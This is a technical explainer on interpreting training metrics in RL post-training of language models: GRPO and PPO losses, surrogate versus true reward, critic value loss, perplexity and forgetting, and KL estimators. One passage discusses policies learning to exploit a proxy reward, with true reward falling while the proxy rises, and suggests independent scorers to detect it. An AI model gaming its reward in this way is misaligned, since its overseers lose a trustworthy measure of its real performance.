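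The length term can easily hide the KL penalty. For the team with β = 0.05, KL would have to reach 6.7 nats per token to offset a length term of −0.33.

As of version 1.6.0, Hugging Face's GRPO trainer defaults to token-level averaging through the "dapo" loss type, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. By default, it also sets β to zero, makes one update per batch, and scales rewards by each group's standard deviation. A run on default settings therefore has no KL term, and its loss curve shows only how much longer the better-scoring responses are. If the loss type were changed to "grpo" and nothing else changed, the logged loss would be zero for the whole run, apart from rounding.

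Response length can still affect training when the loss curve is flat. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the original GRPO objective artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The objective divides each response's loss by its length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. This averaging keeps length out of the printed loss but lets it bias the gradient. Token-level averaging reduces the bias, and dividing by a constant removes it, but with a constant the printed loss still depends on length.

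Two other settings change the printed value. If each batch feeds several updates, the ratios move away from 1 after the first update and the loss can dip. With the default clipping range of 0.2 and per-response averaging, the example group's loss can't go below −0.2 before the penalty, and the next batch starts from zero again. The dip measures how far the updates moved the policy on one batch. Teams also often generate responses with a separate, faster engine whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's. By default, the trainer then drops any response to which it assigns more than three times the probability the engine did. This removes the response's advantage too, so the remaining advantages may not sum to zero.

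These identities make the loss useful as a limited check on the code. In a run with one update per batch, per-response averaging and no dropped responses, the loss should equal β times the logged KL. Any other value points to a wrong mask, a stale copy of the policy or a misread setting. A textbook chapter from Manning likewise treats the GRPO loss mainly as a sanity check. It also recommends watching the advantages, whose mean should stay near zero by design and whose standard deviation reflects the strength of the learning signal.

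### The function that the gradient climbs

Unlike the printed loss, the mean reward is nearly GRPO's objective, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes it. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, leaving out the KL penalty and length normalization, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin(√p) for each prompt when it uses fresh samples, where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. A pass-or-fail reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by this gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p).

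This function rewards progress on very hard and very easy prompts more than progress in the middle. If success on one prompt rises from 1% to 5% while success on another falls from 50% to 44%, average success falls from 25.5% to 24.5%, but the sum of the two arcsine terms rises by 0.13. So a small decline in mean reward does not prove that the optimizer is failing. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares gradient estimators on language-model and control tasks, models the expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true gradient as c/√(1 + v/B), where B is the batch size, v the noise level and c the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. With GRPO's scaling by the standard deviation, c was below 1 in the language-model tasks, so even an unlimited batch would give a gradient that differs in direction from the true one.

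### Surrogate reward and true reward

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018, published at ICLR in 2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how well the surrogate objective tracks the reward. They trained agents to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using PPO and TRPO, an older method that limits the KL of each update. Both methods improve a surrogate computed from a batch of past behavior. At several stages of training, the researchers moved the weights along the direction of the next update and along a random direction, and computed the surrogate and the true reward at each resulting setting of the weights. For the humanoid task, they estimated each true reward from a million state-action pairs (one moment of the simulation plus the action taken).

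Early in training, the surrogate and true reward landscapes roughly agreed. Later, they often disagreed when the surrogate was computed from about 2,000 pairs, as in standard implementations, and steps that raised the surrogate lowered the true reward. Sampling noise explained only part of this. When Ilyas and colleagues used several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's steps followed the true reward much more closely, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered it. The finding is therefore that the surrogate can be a poor guide to true reward at a given step. It doesn't show that the methods fail, since the agents kept improving over the run as a whole.

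The gradient estimates were noisy too. Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true gradient from ten million pairs and compared it with the algorithms' estimates. The cosine similarity between the two was low, fell as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative on the harder tasks.

Comparable measurements on language models are scarce. *RLVR Reward Landscape*, the closest in design, is a draft case study of a half-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO for 150 steps to sort names alphabetically. At each saved checkpoint, it perturbs the weights along two random directions, on a grid of 441 points, and computes the surrogate, the reward and the KL from the checkpoint. But it reports only how KL and reward correlate, not whether the surrogate agreed with the reward. From step 10 on, perturbed policies with higher KL from the checkpoint tended to score lower. Measurements along random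 directions would in any case be weak evidence about the direction of the actual update. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, maps reward and response length around its checkpoints, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) maps success rates under perturbed weights, but neither maps the surrogate.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies the inner-product rule to a real run. It trains the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B against a proxy reward and uses gradients to predict how each step will change a more trusted expert reward. The predictions were overwhelmingly positive even when the expert reward was falling. Around step 560 the estimate turned negative, but the predicted drop was much smaller than the real one. The paper suggests that incoherence, hallucination or excessive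 length can make reward collapse suddenly, which a linear estimate would miss.

Language models may have problems like those Ilyas and colleagues found in MuJoCo. The surrogate's error can grow with response length because, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains, the surrogate is a first-order approximation that adds up the changes at individual tokens and ignores how they compound. If an update makes every token of a response 0.1% more likely, a 100-token response becomes 10.5% more likely, and the first-order estimate is 10%. A 4,000-token response becomes 54 times as likely, but the estimate is 5 times. Gradient estimates for language models can also be noisy. *GradAlign* (2026) computed similarities between policy gradients twice, with different random seeds, on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30 with 32 responses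 per problem, and at 0.79 with 512. Hugging Face's trainer samples eight per prompt by default, although a training batch also averages over many prompts. Few studies have measured whether a language model's surrogate and true reward drift apart over a run as they did in MuJoCo.

### The value loss

PPO runs also log a value loss for the critic, a network that predicts, from a partly finished response, the average reward the policy would get by continuing from there. PPO subtracts this prediction when it computes advantages, so that a token gets credit only for doing better than expected. Trainers fit the critic to the rewards of sampled responses. A low value loss means that the critic fits those rewards, but its predictions may still be far from the true averages.

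Ilyas and colleagues found a large gap of this kind on a walking task. The critic had a small error on its training targets, even on held-out data, but its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. Agents that used the critic as a baseline still earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

The evidence from language models is much better here, because a researcher can restart a model from any point in a response and sample new endings. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter math model, averaging 256 endings to get a near-exact value for each reasoning step. The critics scored 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks on explained variance, the standard metric, which suggested they were well trained. Yet the share of predictions within 0.05 of the near-exact value started low and reached only 65%. For most of training,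 the critic was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Replacing it with averages over nine sampled endings raised test accuracy. Since the two runs differed only in how they estimated values, the critic's errors probably did hurt performance.

A partial explanation comes from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. When only the final answer earns a reward R, a common setup trains the critic to predict R at every one of the T tokens. The loss for one response, which is the average squared gap between prediction and R, then splits into two parts:

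$$\text{value loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

Here v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The last term is the variance of the predictions, so it penalizes any variation within the response. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2 for the first half of a response and 0.9 after a key step, and the answer turns out correct. A critic that predicts exactly these values has a loss of 0.325, while one that predicts 0.55 throughout has a loss of 0.2025. Over enough responses, the true values would still give the lowest average loss. The target is therefore correct, but training on limited data pushes the critic toward constant predictions.

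In the *TPPO* (2026) runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions within each response grew flatter. The estimated true values jumped sharply at some steps, and the critic's predictions sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The paper shows that when the critic's prediction and the true value change in opposite directions between two points, the advantages at those points are ranked in the wrong order. Training the critic at only three or four spaced positions per response raised average accuracy on seven math benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6%. Using three random positions gave 36.6%, so removing most positions from the critic's loss was not enough by itself.

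A falling value loss is weak evidence that the advantage estimates are accurate. A team can test them directly by sampling a few dozen endings from selected points in a few responses. This requires extra generation, but the team needs to do it only occasionally.

### What to log instead

The average reward on prompts that the run does not train on is closest to what most readers want from the loss curve. Hugging Face's trainer leaves evaluation off by default, so the team has to enable it and supply a held-out set. The set also has to be large enough. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success rate near 50% and one response per prompt, 128 prompts give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a five-point rise could easily be noise. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points. Using the same prompts at every evaluation also helps because it keeps their difficulty constant.

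Held-out prompts show whether improvement extends beyond the training prompts, but not whether the policy has learned to exploit the reward, because an exploit that works on one set of prompts will often work on another. To detect exploits, the team needs a different scorer, such as human raters, a judge from another model family or, for code, a hidden set of tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the rewards can be calculated exactly. As optimization of a proxy reward grows stronger, the proxy keeps rising, while the true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

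If a program checks answers against known solutions, the training reward may already be close to the intended objective, so a second scorer adds less. With a learned reward model, a second scorer is worth using even if it runs less often, say every 50 steps on a few hundred prompts.

Several easily computed metrics help explain a change in held-out reward. Average response length, logged separately for correct and wrong answers, explains most of the movement in a token-averaged loss. The share of groups in which every response got the same reward, which Hugging Face's trainer logs as "frac_reward_zero_std", shows how much of the batch carries no learning signal. When that share approaches 1, either the prompts have become too easy, in which case the mean reward is high, or they were too hard from the start, in which case it is low.

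## Reading pretraining perplexity during post-training

Held-out reward shows whether a model is gaining the skill its trainers want. Teams also track perplexity on web text to check whether the model is losing something it already had, usually knowledge or fluency. A model that has lost knowledge of chemistry should get worse at predicting chemistry papers, and one that has started to write gibberish should have higher perplexity on ordinary English.

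Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text that people have written. It doesn't test the text the model generates or its answers to questions.

### How perplexity can rise without a loss of skill

Suppose that after a certain phrase, authors on the web write one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and that the model has learned these odds. Its perplexity at that point is

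$$\exp(-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 1.84$$

which is the lowest value any model can reach there. Now suppose post-training makes the model more decisive, as if it cubed both probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1. They become 0.927 and 0.073. The authors haven't changed their habits, so the perplexity is now

$$\exp(-0.7 \ln 0.927 - 0.3 \ln 0.073) = 2.31$$

| | Before | After sharpening |
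|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common token | 0.7 | 0.927 |
| Perplexity on the authors' text | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Perplexity on the model's own text | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy of one sample, if the common token is right | 70% | 93% |
| Chance that eight samples include the rare token | 94% | 45% |

The most likely token is the same, so always choosing it gives the same output as before. If the common token is the right answer, a single sample is right more often than before. Dividing the model's log-probabilities by three and rescaling also recovers the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Perplexity has therefore risen 26% with no loss of information and possibly with better answers.

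The last row of the table shows a drawback, though. If the rare token is the right one, eight samples used to include it nearly every time and now miss it more than half the time. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong, so a sharpened model can be harder to improve.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with RLHF-trained versions on nine collections of text. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even on chat data much like the data used to train them. On their own writing, the RLHF models had lower perplexity and gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but it probably doesn't fully explain it. Further training should easily undo a mere change of temperature,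 yet the RLHF models still had higher perplexity after further training on the same kinds of text. We can't tell from this comparison whether the remaining gap was lost knowledge.

*Hyperfitting*, which means fine-tuning a model until its training loss is close to zero, is a more extreme case. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), perplexity on held-out text rose from about 1 to more than 10, while the share of distinct words in the model's output under greedy decoding rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. In about 38% of steps, the fine-tuned model picked a token that was not the original model's most likely token, so fine-tuning did more than sharpen the original distribution. More distinct words mean less repetition, but not necessarily correct content.

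### How a flat average can hide a loss

Overall perplexity can also stay nearly flat while the model gets much worse on one kind of text. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a web sample come from legal contracts, and the model's loss on them rises from 2 to 4 nats. Its perplexity on contracts goes from 7.4 to 55, a serious problem for anyone who uses it to read contracts. But the average loss rises by only 0.02 nats, so an overall perplexity of 10 becomes 10.2. If the model also improves by 0.02 nats on everything else, the overall figure barely changes.

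Something similar happens with benchmark scores. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained vision-language models with reinforcement learning on one domain at a time and tested them on a broad suite. Scores on an object-counting benchmark fell by as much as 67% relative to the starting model, but the suite average barely changed because science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs. Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a *worst-k curve*, which shows the average change over the k benchmarks that fell the most, for every k from one to the size of the suite. The same curve works for perplexity by domain.

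An average over prompts within a single benchmark has this weakness too. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) split the change in average accuracy into two parts: the gain from each prompt's starting accuracy to its best so far, and the drop from that best to its current accuracy. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on correct math solutions in the order a reinforcement learning run had produced them. The gain was 15.6 points and the drop was 7.9, so average accuracy rose by 7.7 points without showing how much the model had learned and then lost.

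### Fluency and the perplexity of generated text

Web-text perplexity checks fluency indirectly, since the model writes nothing during the test. Some teams instead have a second model score the policy's output, or have the policy score its own. They call all of these numbers perplexity, but a low value on generated text can be a bad sign.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored generated continuations with OLMo2-13B. A repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" unusually had the highest. Repetition is easy to predict, so a policy can lower its perplexity by falling into a loop. A policy's perplexity on its own output also tends to fall as the policy becomes more certain. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), a 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity on its own output was 7.10 before post-training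 and 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 6.25 after PPO and 6.15 after DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The paper interprets the decline as growing determinism.

Very high perplexity values are more informative. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports on a variant of RLHF that failed to produce human-like text when applied directly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,343.56 on the test samples, against 7.24 with the standard KL penalty, a gap large enough to recognize without a calibrated threshold. With Llama-2-7B, the same two methods gave 7.15 and 5.48, so a threshold based on the first model's results would not have flagged the second.

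Perplexity on human text can sometimes reveal oversharpening, which improves perplexity on generated text. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) trains a model to fill in masked tokens and switches to a different loss in a late stage. Perplexity on generated samples improved quickly in that stage, but later samples lost diversity. The paper therefore stops at the first checkpoint whose validation perplexity is 15% above its value before the switch. Validation perplexity sometimes rose past this threshold and later fell back below it, so checking only the last checkpoint could have missed the crossing. The 15% threshold was chosen empirically for that model family, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit RLHF.

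### Pretraining loss as a predictor across base models

Much of the trust in perplexity comes from comparing base models, rather than from tracking one model during post-training. Base models with lower pretraining loss often perform better after post-training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where many complete training runs were feasible. They pretrained small language models on human games and fine-tuned them on lines of play written out as reasoning. They then used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The main analysis covers 36 runs, which vary in model size (20 million to 680 million parameters) and in the amount of pretraining before post-training.

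Before reinforcement learning, the Spearman correlation between pretraining loss and reward was −0.92, where −1 would mean that models with lower loss always had higher reward. An exponential curve explained 70% of the variance in reward (R² = 0.70) and a straight line 51%. In the exponential fit, reward is about 1.6 times as high when loss is 0.05 nats lower. After reinforcement learning, the correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the compute used for that stage rose from 10^16 to 10^20 operations. At 10^20 operations, the exponential curve's R² was 0.98.

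Shen and colleagues also tested how well the fitted law predicts reward for model sizes left out of the fit. When they held out all the runs of one size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error in reward was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the largest. The error was therefore about three times as large when predicting a larger model from smaller ones, which is what most people want from such a law. A 1-billion-parameter model tested on math showed the same general pattern across 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

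The chess models all learned from human games by predicting the next token, and differed in size and in how long they trained. Loss is a much weaker guide when the training recipes differ. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 models of 1 billion parameters with different pretraining data and objectives, and tries to predict which of two will do better after supervised fine-tuning. It calls perplexity "a misleading indicator", and its own indicators cut the error rate by more than half. Models from different developers also usually split text into different tokens, so their per-token perplexities aren't comparable.

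The choice of text may matter more than the choice between likelihood and accuracy. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied base models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters. The models' scores on standard multiple-choice tests correlated only weakly with the quality of their medical answers after instruction tuning. The researchers then built pairs of answers of similar length, one that met every criterion for a task and one that broke a few, and counted how often each base model gave the better answer a higher probability. On a benchmark of complex instructions, this count correlated at 0.91 with performance after tuning. The count is still based on likelihood, but it uses text that resembles the target and compares probabilities instead of averaging them.

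A team that plans to use reinforcement learning can also sample answers from the base model and measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), base checkpoints with higher pass@k generally also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

### Changes in perplexity within one run

None of these results show that a model is getting worse when its perplexity rises during post-training. Across base models, lower loss usually comes from more pretraining, which also builds skills. Within a post-training run the objective is a different one, and the inner-product rule gives no reason to expect the earlier relation to survive that switch. (Pooling checkpoints from several runs can mix the two relations together, which is a statistical trap of its own.)

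During supervised fine-tuning, perplexity can rise while a model's answers improve, or fall while they get worse. In *LIMA* (2023), perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during fine-tuning, and so did the quality of the model's answers as judged by ChatGPT. Stopping when perplexity began to rise would have produced a worse model. The trainers instead chose checkpoints by hand, using 50 validation examples.

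Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found the reverse. They fine-tuned models on a game in which the player must make 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in a changed version of the test. Loss on held-out problems kept falling, but those problems used the original rules, so the loss didn't show that accuracy under the changed rules peaked early and then declined. In a broader math pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on six benchmarks outside math fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6.

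Likelihood did track forgetting in the coding experiments of *Endogenous Forgetting*. Shen and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model twice on the same correct solutions, once in their original order and once shuffled. Both runs fitted the current batch about equally well. On solutions from earlier batches, the shuffled run's loss kept falling, while the ordered run's loss flattened and crept up. The ordered run also finished 12.4 points below its best accuracy, compared with 4.3 for the shuffled run. The loss was measured on worked solutions to the same kind of problem, so it was connected to the skill fairly directly, much more so than loss on a random sample of web pages would be.

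Studies of reinforcement learning have measured lost skills more than perplexity. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base checkpoints and saw almost no change on six benchmarks outside math, while supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training target, likewise found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. These results are less reassuring given that Kumar and colleagues found collapses hidden by a flat average. None of the three studies plots web-text perplexity against retained skills over the checkpoints of an RLHF run, which a trainer would need to convert, say, a 5% rise in perplexity into an expected loss of skill. KL to the reference model, the other common candidate for predicting forgetting, has its own problems.

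A trainer can estimate how much of a rise in perplexity comes from uniform sharpening by choosing the single temperature that minimizes the policy's loss on half of the held-out text, then recomputing the loss on the other half at that temperature. In the two-token example, a temperature of 3 brings perplexity back from 2.31 to 1.84. For real policies, this correction will probably remove only part of the rise. When Shen and colleagues fitted this kind of sharpening to their chess models, it explained the changes only moderately well, and the best exponent varied widely between positions. On hard puzzles, training promoted correct moves that had previously had very low probability, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Any rise that remains after the correction may come from new skills, lost skills or a change of style, so it is a reason to run task tests rather than a measure of damage.

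### When a better score comes before a worse result

Teams often pass the checkpoint with the best benchmark score to the next training stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice with hundreds of models and seven math benchmarks. Repeating the same fine-tuning data for up to eight epochs gave better scores after fine-tuning than two epochs, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving through four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. In some cases, models given the extra fine-tuning ended up worse than models that went straight to reinforcement learning.

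The loss on held-out fine-tuning examples better predicted results after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results is given below for models trained with different numbers of examples and epochs.

| Predictor, measured after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 |
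| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss turned upward with too many epochs, even as accuracy kept rising. The two-token example suggests this could matter because a model that concentrates probability on its most likely answer scores better now but loses the variety GRPO needs to find better answers. Pass@64 measures that variety directly, but it requires generating many samples.

A rising held-out loss was harmless in *LIMA* but a warning sign in *Quagmires* because the two teams needed different things from a checkpoint. The *LIMA* team wanted good answers from the checkpoint itself, while Kang and colleagues wanted a good starting point for another training stage. Held-out loss also stops working when the candidates were trained on different fine-tuning datasets, because each loss then depends partly on how hard its own validation text is. Pass@64 still worked in that case, with rank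 correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

Pretraining loss can fail in a similar way. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving on benchmarks up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

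"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. The paper tests this by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models pretrained for different lengths of time. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the noise fell at first, then rose once this damage outweighed the better starting value. Fine-tuning at a sufficiently high fixed learning rate had the same effect. A team choosing between base checkpoints could compare their perplexity after a short, identical fine-tune instead of before it.

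This doesn't overturn the chess result. The 1-billion-parameter math model that followed the chess pattern was trained on 200 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the number at which OLMo-1B's results began to worsen, and Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning. The relation between pretraining loss and later results may well hold over a wide range and then reverse.

### Mixing pretraining text into the objective

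Some trainers don't just monitor the fit to pretraining text but also optimize it, as InstructGPT's did in 2022. With their added term, the reinforcement learning objective J becomes

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The coefficient γ sets the weight given to fitting pretraining text. Kumar and colleagues describe this method, PPO-ptx, as effective but awkward to run, since it needs a stream of pretraining data throughout the stage.

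Mixing a small amount of pretraining data into supervised fine-tuning can substantially reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures forgetting as the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and fits it separately for each domain of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In the fitted law, mixing in a share p of pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For Wikipedia, where mixing helped less than in other domains, B was about 287, so a 1% share reduces forgetting as much as making the model about 3.9 times larger. Mixing barely changed the loss on the new task.

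When a run mixes pretraining data into post-training, low perplexity on text similar to that data mainly shows that the mixing is working. The team should therefore also track perplexity on some domains kept out of the mixture.

### A procedure for using perplexity

The team should choose the held-out text before the run. A few hundred documents from each of several domains, including rare ones that users depend on, such as contracts or a smaller language, are more useful than one large web sample. Documents written after the pretraining data ended are best, because the model can't have memorized them. Li and colleagues used new scientific papers and news stories for this reason in their comparison of RLHF models. If a further training stage will follow, the team should add held-out fine-tuning responses. Correct solutions that the model produced earlier are also worth including, because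 they tracked forgetting well in the coding experiments. The code has to cut long documents into windows the same way every time, since a model predicts better with more context.

Chat models receive their input in a template, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Perplexity on web documents should be measured without the template, as in pretraining, so that it can be compared with the base model's. Placing a web page inside an assistant's turn would test how likely the model is to reply with a random web page, and a good assistant should become less likely to do that. Held-out responses should be in the exact template used in training, with only the response tokens counted. Their baseline should be the checkpoint at the start of the stage, because the base model may never have seen the template. The two kinds of measurement should be plotted separately.

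The team should then report the change in loss for each domain, in nats per token, and identify the domain where loss rose most. Scoring the same documents every time removes most of the noise. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across documents, 400 documents give a standard error of 0.0025 nats. When a domain has clearly worsened, the temperature correction shows how much of the change is uniform sharpening.

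Finally, each domain needs a test of task performance. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) separately counts the questions a model got right before post-training but wrong afterwards, and those it got wrong before but right afterwards. The change in overall accuracy gives only the difference between these counts. Harmon also corrects for guessing, which makes a large difference on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses randomly and independently on 1,000 four-choice questions before and after post-training will change about 188 answers from right to wrong without forgetting anything.

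Suppose the loss on contracts rises by 0.10 nats, and the temperature correction reduces the rise to 0.02. Of 400 questions about contracts, 40 went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. Uncorrected perplexity rose by 11%, but the net loss is only 2 questions, so the team can reasonably let the run continue. If the rise were still 0.30 nats after the correction, and 90 questions had gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss would be 60 questions, with a standard error of about 11. The model would then have lost some of its ability with contracts, and the team would have good reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint or add contracts to the training mix.

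## Estimating the KL divergence to the reference model

The curve labeled "KL" compares the policy with the reference model on text the policy has just generated, whereas perplexity on web pages involves one model and a fixed set of documents. Two teams can log different KL values for the same policy if they use different estimators. Even when the logged value is correct, a penalty built from the same estimate can do nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model.

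### The choices behind one number

In the earlier yes-or-no example, where the policy says "yes" with probability 0.9 and the reference model with 0.5, reverse KL is 0.368 nats and forward KL is 0.511. The gap widens as the policy loses variety. If the policy answered "yes" 99.9% of the time, reverse KL would be 0.685 and forward KL 2.76, because forward KL becomes large when the policy rarely gives answers that the reference model often gives. Estimating forward KL requires responses from the reference model, which a reinforcement learning run doesn't normally generate, so most training logs show an estimate of reverse KL.

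The KL estimate depends on the prompts as much as on the direction of the divergence, so a new mix of training prompts can change the estimate even if the weights stay the same.

The KL estimate also depends on the text that follows each prompt, because the models' next-token probabilities depend on everything written so far. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared trained models at fixed prefixes (partial responses) written by the initial model. Fixed prefixes make runs easy to compare. But when out-of-date weights generated the training responses, some runs collapsed while the KL measured on those responses showed no sign of it, presumably because the policy had gone wrong in contexts that only the newer weights would reach.

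Finally, the trainer has to average the KL over tokens or responses. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a mean KL of 0.02 nats per token, and another of 900 tokens with a mean of 0.002. Their totals are 2.0 and 1.8 nats, so the mean KL per response is 1.9. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.0038, while averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.011. All three numbers could be logged as "KL", but Pinsker's inequality applies to the KL per response, 1.9.

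### The k1 and k3 estimators

For each token the policy samples, the trainer can look up its probability under both models. Let r be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators of reverse KL are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The names go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. In the example they give the following values.

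| Sampled token | Probability under the policy | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| "No" | 0.1 | 5 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average under the policy | – | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Both averages equal the true reverse KL, 0.368, though neither estimator returns that value for any single token. The extra term in k3, r − 1, doesn't change the mean because it averages zero when the tokens come from the policy. It also makes k3 nonnegative, whereas k1 can be negative even when averaged over a small batch.

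People usually choose k3 because it is less noisy than k1, but whether it is less noisy depends on how far apart the models are. In the example, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. If the policy answered "yes" only 55% of the time, the true KL would be 0.005, and the standard deviations would be 0.1 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. Estimating that KL to within about 10% would take roughly 40,000 independent samples with k1 and two with k3. Early in a run, when the models are still close, k3 therefore gives a much smoother curve. Later it can spike, because r has no upper limit. A single token to which the reference model assigns 1,000 times the policy's probability contributes 992 to the sum of k3, but only −6.9 to the sum of k1.

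A trainer can avoid the noise at each token by computing the exact KL at each prefix from both models' full next-token distributions. In the example, the result is 0.368 whichever token the policy sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* builds on this idea, known as Rao–Blackwellization. The calculation requires more memory, and the result for whole responses is still an estimate because the prefixes are sampled.

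The averages above also require tokens sampled from the current policy. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page, k3 on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. If the reference model had generated the tokens in the example, k3 would average 1.27, far from the two KL divergences of 0.368 and 0.511. A team that plots k3 on stored responses from another model is therefore not plotting an estimate of either divergence.

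### How a correct value can give a wrong gradient

When KL is part of the objective, the trainer needs its gradient as well as its value. A change in the weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways: it changes the value of k at each token, and it changes how often the policy samples each token. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

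Adding k to the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through sampling. Subtracting k from the reward gives only the second, because the trainer then treats k as a fixed number. An estimator with the right average can therefore still give the wrong gradient, which is the central finding of *A Comedy of Estimators*. Of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues studied, only k1 in the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL over whole responses.

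The two-answer policy shows how large the errors can be. Let a single weight θ set the chance of "yes" to 1/(1 + e^−θ). When that chance is 90%, the slope of the true reverse KL in θ is 0.198. Training subtracts β times this slope, so a positive value pulls the policy back toward 50%. The last column gives the training results for the two language models described below.

| Estimator and placement | Average value | Expected slope in θ | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
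|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
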